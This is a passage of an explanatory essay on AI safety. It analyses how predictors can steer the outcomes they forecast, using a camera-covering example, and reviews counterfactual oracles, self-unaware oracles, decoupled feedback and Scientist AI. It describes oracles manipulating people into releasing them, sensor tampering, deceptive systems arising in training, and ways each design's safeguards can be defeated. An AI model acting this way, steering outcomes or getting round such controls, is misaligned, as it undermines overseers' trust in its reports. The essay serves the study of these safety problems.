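Their second example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have a reason to change those opinions. For instance, a more emotional user might be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, and the system would benefit from controlling them if it could. But no arrow leads from the posts to the original opinions, so the system has no control incentive on them.

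Deleting an information link into the predictor's decision leaves all of the predictor's control paths in place, because those paths lead away from the decision.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a predictor forecasts the camera's next reading and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent reads the forecast, covers the lens if the forecast is "good", and otherwise leaves the lens alone. The control path is

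forecast → cover → reading → score.

A "good" forecast scores 1, because the picture always produces a "good" reading. A "bad" forecast leaves the lens open, so the camera shows "bad" half the time and the forecast scores 0.5 on average.

The predictor can learn this from its own forecasts and scores, without seeing the cover. If it tries each forecast ten times and keeps the one that scores better, "good" will be right all ten times, and "bad" has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well. The agent responds after the forecast, so hiding its actions can only mean hiding the record of earlier rounds.

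Suppose the designers sometimes withhold the forecast from the agent and score only the rounds in which they do. Without the forecast, the agent leaves the lens alone. Both forecasts then score 0.5, so the scoring favors neither. The table also includes a case where the room is good only 30 percent of the time, so an open camera shows "good" 34 percent of the time.

| Chance that the room is good | Rounds that count | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" |
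|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Agent reads the forecast | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Designers withhold the forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Agent reads the forecast | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | Designers withhold the forecast | 0.34 | 0.66 |

In the last two rows, a predictor scored on the rounds that the agent reads should forecast "good", even though the room is usually bad. Scoring it on the withheld rounds instead makes "bad" the best forecast.

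A predictor can also make self-fulfilling forecasts without trying to raise its score. Suppose the room is good half the time, and an action-blind predictor starts by forecasting "good" and "bad" at random, then forecasts whichever reading has been more common. The random forecasts lead to "good" readings 75 percent of the time, so it settles on "good". The agent then covers the lens in every round, and the predictor's estimate of how often the camera shows "good" climbs towards 100 percent.

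The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes this kind of drift in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021). In his example, people secretly watch a program's predictions about share prices. When it keeps predicting that a share will rise, they buy the share, which pushes up the price. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of falls are therefore wrong more often than its predictions of rises, and it gradually stops predicting falls.

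Byrnes suggests that people could avoid looking at the program's expectations, avoid acting on them in ways that affect its later data, or give it a record of what they did. A program given data on the purchases can learn that the price rose because people acted on its expectation. Similarly, a camera predictor that receives the agent's actions can separate the rounds when the camera was covered from those when it was open, and learn that the open camera shows "good" only half the time. Byrnes adds that a predictor with this information could still make mistakes early in its training.

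The record corrects the predictor's belief about the room but doesn't change the scores. A "good" forecast still earns 1.0 when the agent reads it, so a predictor that tries to maximise its score will still forecast "good". It now also has the information to work out why that forecast succeeds.

The case with the usually bad room shows the difference between drifting and steering. A predictor that begins with undistorted readings estimates a 34 percent chance of "good" and forecasts "bad". The agent leaves the lens open, and the readings keep confirming the estimate. A predictor that only updates its estimate can keep forecasting "bad" indefinitely, but one that experiments to raise its score will discover that forecasting "good" scores higher.

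### The counterfactual oracle

The predictor can steer the outcome through the agent, which sees the forecast when deciding what to do. Hiding the forecast from the agent can help because it removes that path, even though hiding the agent's actions from the predictor does not help.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base a design on this idea. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that earned rewards in the usual way would give that answer.

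Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. In most rounds, the designers switch it off as soon as it has answered, give it no reward, and then read the answer. In a small random share of rounds, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true outcome and pays the reward. In the notation used here,

R = W · S(y, o),

where o is the answer, y is the true value of whatever the question was about, and W is 1 in a withheld round and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(y − o)², which rewards the oracle most, on average, for reporting the value it expects. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of y when nobody reads the answer. An answer that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because they can read it only in rounds that carry no reward.

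A proper scoring rule does not keep a predictor from steering the outcome if its answer changes that outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a natural profit between 0 and 25, which it earned when nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70 percent of the natural profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. If the oracle published a forecast of 6 for a company with a natural profit of 6, the company earned 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts could get a perfect score by forecasting 10.5 for that company, because the company would then earn 10.5.

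The counterfactual oracle instead learned the natural profits, and its error fell to zero in withheld rounds but not on published forecasts. If it forecasts every natural profit exactly and people ask about the companies equally often, the formula implies a typical error of about 4.4 on published forecasts. This is a drawback when forecasting profits, because users want to know what will happen after they read the forecast, but an advantage with the camera, because the designer wants the reading from an open lens.

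The design depends on the automatic scoring system being secure and the oracle maximizing only the reward for the current question. It also works only for questions whose outcomes a machine can check when nobody has read the answer. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if somebody tests that treatment in the rounds where the answer is withheld. Learning is also slow, because if the designers withhold one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores.

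*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* points out that a withheld answer might still influence the world through a side channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after withholding the first one's answer, because the first oracle may then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer instead of the world the designers want to know about.

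Suppose the agent listens to two predictors and covers the camera's lens if it reads "good" from either. The designers withhold each forecast independently in 10 percent of rounds and score it only in those rounds. If the second predictor always forecasts "good", the agent reads that forecast in 90 percent of the first predictor's scored rounds. The camera then shows "good" in 95 percent of the first predictor's scored rounds. Each predictor can therefore learn to forecast "good" from the other's effect on the camera, although neither can affect its own score. Withholding both forecasts in the same rounds would fix this.

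The design fails the graphical criterion if a single diagram covers all rounds. That diagram contains a control path, because the forecast affects the cover, the cover affects the reading, and the reading affects the score. But these effects never all occur in the same round. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change. Drawing a separate diagram for each kind of round solves the problem here, because the forecast does not affect the cover in withheld rounds, and the reading does not affect the score in the others.

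Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits the harm an answer can do, but the oracle can still influence what it predicts. The camera predictor, for example, has only two possible answers and can still make its forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which reading the answer does not change which answer is best. The question about the usually bad room fails this test, because the better forecast changes from "bad" to "good" if the agent reads it.

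### The self-unaware oracle

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) comes closer to hiding actions. It proposes a predictor whose world model does not single out the predictor itself, its outputs or their effects. Such a system might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project without concluding that it is that project. People looking for a cancer treatment would ask it for the most likely scenario in which somebody finds a cure within ten years, then test the treatment themselves.

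Byrnes claimed that a system with no knowledge of its own existence could not manipulate people or try to preserve itself. In the discussion below the post, he distinguished two ways a system can come to favour actions with good results. It can repeat an action that happened to work, as an evolving population of bacteria does, or it can foresee the result and choose the action for that reason, as people do. Self-unawareness is meant to prevent the second.

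The camera predictor that tried each forecast ten times is like the bacteria, because it learned to exploit the cover without knowing that the cover existed. Byrnes accepts that this kind of optimisation can happen without self-awareness, but thinks it is much easier to control. A commenter is less confident and imagines a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security flaw, then on the network, and eventually floods the internet with requests because the replies contain zeros. The commenter admits that this would take a lot of luck, but warns against underestimating how lucky a powerful optimiser can be.

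The main objection is that a capable predictor may work out that it exists. Another commenter argues that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, and that nobody knows how to train a powerful predictor that lacks this knowledge. Byrnes conceded that one of his three examples was not clearly self-unaware and described the whole post as brainstorming.

The system's data can also contain information about the system. If the oracle finds a cancer cure, newspapers will write about it. When people then ask it for an Alzheimer's cure, it may predict that the famous oracle in Mexico will find one, and try to guess what that oracle would recommend. Byrnes suggests asking instead about a world without AI oracles. Removing every trace of the system from the data would be difficult. One commenter had worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from its customer data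 to a legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people.

Self-knowledge doesn't always lead to steering either. In his 2021 post, Byrnes imagines a learner that has to guess its own internal activity from the moment before. It could learn to describe itself fairly well without choosing that activity to make its later guesses easier.

The same post describes an error that a predictor can make only if it knows how the agent responds to its forecasts. Suppose the agent calls a repair crew whenever the forecast is "bad", and the predictor considers such visits very unlikely. The predictor might then reject "bad" because that forecast would lead to an improbable visit, when it should conclude that forecasting "bad" makes a visit likely. Byrnes expects the error to become rarer as a system learns to monitor its own reasoning, and regards it as one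 of many imperfect habits of thought that training has to correct.

Byrnes gave up the requirement in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019), published about two weeks after the first post. He calls self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and suggests that it could make a predictor worse. For example, a system may need to know how it arrived at a belief to judge whether the belief is reliable.

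### Feedback that the forecast cannot change

Byrnes replaced self-unawareness with rules about training. The designers choose the training data and its order before training starts, and they stop all learning before anyone asks the system a question. During training, the system guesses hidden parts of files that already exist. Its guesses can't change those files, so it has no way to control what it is predicting, whether or not it knows about itself.

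Byrnes later called this "postdiction", because the answer already exists when the system guesses. Language models learn this way when they guess the next word of a text that somebody wrote years earlier. He argues that a system can become good at predicting the future as a by-product. In 2019 he claimed that this training gives a system no reason to seek data that is easy to predict, but he later added a note that he had become less confident of this.

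The learning method also matters. Suppose a program accidentally changes the stored answer by exploiting a flaw in the computer's memory. Trial-and-error learning would reward the trick and make it more common. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, only traces how each internal number affected the error through the program's intended calculations. It leaves out effects that pass through the memory flaw, so it has no tendency to strengthen the trick. Byrnes presents this as an improvement but not as complete protection.

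A live system may need feedback about a world it is already influencing. Decoupled feedback breaks the control path by judging a forecast or action against something other than the state it has affected. The study of reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues uses the term for feedback on hypothetical situations. In the *Agent Incentives* version, the designers of the system that recommends posts replace actual clicks with a separately trained model's predictions of what the user would have clicked before the system changed the user's opinions. The system then can't raise its score by changing those opinions, but it still has a reason to recommend posts that the user would originally have liked.

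The designers could collect camera readings before anyone acts on a forecast, train a model on them, and score the predictor against that model. In the room that is good half the time, the model would predict "good" in half the rounds, and covering the lens would no longer raise the score of a "good" forecast.

This works only if the separate model describes the original situation. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn that a model of clicks trained on users whose opinions had already changed would include the effects of that change. If the camera designers trained their model on rounds in which the agent read random forecasts, it would assign "good" a probability of 75 percent, and the predictor would again learn to forecast "good".

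A model trained only on old readings also goes out of date. If the room starts to deteriorate, the score will keep rewarding forecasts that match its earlier condition. The designers could update the model with readings from new rounds in which they withhold the forecast, but they would then face the counterfactual oracle's problems with side channels and other predictors.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements are true and is supposed to have no preference about which are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) gives a formal argument for the Predictor's safety.

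The training aims to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. The evidence consists of statements labelled with their context. If a caretaker who wants to go home writes that the room is fine, the system should learn that the caretaker wrote this, but need not treat it as true. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the framework is meant to avoid copying human biases and drives, and suggests that such copying could account for some current misbehaviour, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

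*AI Safety* also describes the training as "consequence-invariant", meaning that a prediction's effects on the world should play no part in the training signal. The camera predictor, for example, would earn no credit for a forecast that proved accurate because it caused the agent to cover the lens. Training on readings taken before anyone acted on a forecast would meet this condition, but training on live readings would not if the agent's response to the forecast had changed them.

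Bengio's probabilistic guarantee applies to a Predictor deployed behind a guard that uses its estimates of harm. Under the argument's assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes more than a chosen amount of harm despite the guard. To do so, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio argues that such patterns are rare among the networks that training could start from, and that training does not directly encourage them.

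Coordination matters because coordinated errors can make a predictor much more likely to miss a plan's harm in every answer. Suppose a predictor underestimated the harm of a plan on 10 percent of questions. If its errors were independent, it would miss the harm on all of ten questions about the plan once in ten billion times. If all ten answers depended on the same false assumption, it could miss the harm on all of them 10 percent of the time. A predictor that wrongly assumed that the lens was open would make coordinated errors, because its estimates of the room's condition, the need for repairs and the danger to visitors would all depend on the same false reading.

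The guarantee therefore depends on how training behaves and on dangerous Predictors being as rare as Bengio argues. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) was more pessimistic about the general problem. It says that a predictor blind to its own consequences would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knew how to design training to make one more likely. Bengio replies that safety and accuracy support each other, because the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. This is a reason to expect training to help, but how much it helps still depends on the assumptions.

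The four designs cut different links, so different changes to the camera example would defeat them.

| Design | Link it cuts | What could bring back the false "good" forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | From the forecast to the agent, in scored rounds | A second predictor that the agent still listens to |
| Self-unaware oracle | From facts about the predictor to its forecast | Trial-and-error training on live readings |
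| Decoupled feedback | From the affected reading to the score | A scoring model trained on covered rounds |
| Scientist AI | From a prediction's consequences to its training signal | Training data that the predictions have already changed |

### What training rewards and what it produces

All four designs are meant to remove a reason for steering, but a trained system might steer without having been rewarded for it. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 post argues that training could produce a deceptive system because it is a simple solution to the training problem. The system would have its own goal and predict well because that helped it get through training.

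Byrnes answers that a predictor doesn't need to plan actions in the world, so a system without that ability should be simpler and predict just as well. The commenter objects that the ability to plan might develop along with skills a predictor does need, such as modelling the world and searching through possibilities. They don't settle the point, and a causal influence diagram can't settle it either, because it shows what would raise the score, not which system training will produce.

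Byrnes himself raises a related difficulty. Some people who suspect that they live in a computer simulation might try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right, a process that had only dealt with events inside the simulation would have started trying to affect the world outside. He thinks a predictor is less likely to do this, since nothing in its training encourages it, but he calls his argument informal.

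*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes another route that the arrows in a diagram do not show. A predictor may treat its own forecast as evidence about things it does not cause. In the example with two camera predictors, suppose both run the same program. If the first forecasts "good", it can infer that the second will too, that the agent will probably read the second forecast, and that the lens will probably be covered. Its expected score is therefore 0.95 for "good" and only 0.5 for "bad", even in rounds when nobody reads the first forecast. The paper therefore considers counterfactual oracles safer only to the degree that they make a predictor ignore its consequences. How far they do so depends on which counterfactual the designers use, how the model represents it, and what other oracles are running.

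### Attaching a planner to a safe predictor

Even if one of these designs works perfectly and the predictor answers every question honestly, an agent can still use its answers to tamper. The predictor correctly predicts that covering the lens guarantees a "good" reading and that repairing the room does not. A planner that tries to maximise "good" readings therefore covers the lens, even though the predictor hasn't steered anything. The planner chooses the action itself, and none of the four designs removes its control path from that action through the camera to the reading.

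Byrnes, who is interested in predictors mainly as components of larger agents, says that proving the predictor safe would be only an "infinitesimal step" towards proving the whole agent safe. He expects such an agent to be dangerously misaligned by default, because the main problem is what the planner values. Bengio also notes that guarantees about the Predictor do not prevent people from using it in an agentic system.

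One design uses the predictor to check the planner. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the Predictor forecasts what the patch might do. It recommends surrounding the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. In the camera example, this check could reject any plan that is likely to stop the reading from depending on the room. The planner would then choose the repair, which gives a 0.9 chance of a "good" reading, over leaving the lens alone, which gives a 0.5 chance.

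Both the planner and the guard need a predictor that receives the proposed action. An action-blind predictor would give the same answer for leaving the lens alone, covering it and repairing the room, so its answer could not help the planner compare plans or the guard reject one. The predictor can receive the proposed action without being rewarded for what its answer leads the planner to do.

The separation is harder to maintain if the predictor keeps learning while the planner acts. Its forecasts change the plans, and the plans change the camera's readings, which become its training data. In the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, the predictor sees the plans and can learn that the readings were "good" because the agent covered the lens. But suppose the designers choose between versions of the predictor by how well they forecast those readings. A version whose forecasts lead the planner to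 cover the lens will then have an advantage over one whose forecasts lead it to repair the room, because a covered camera's readings are easier to predict.
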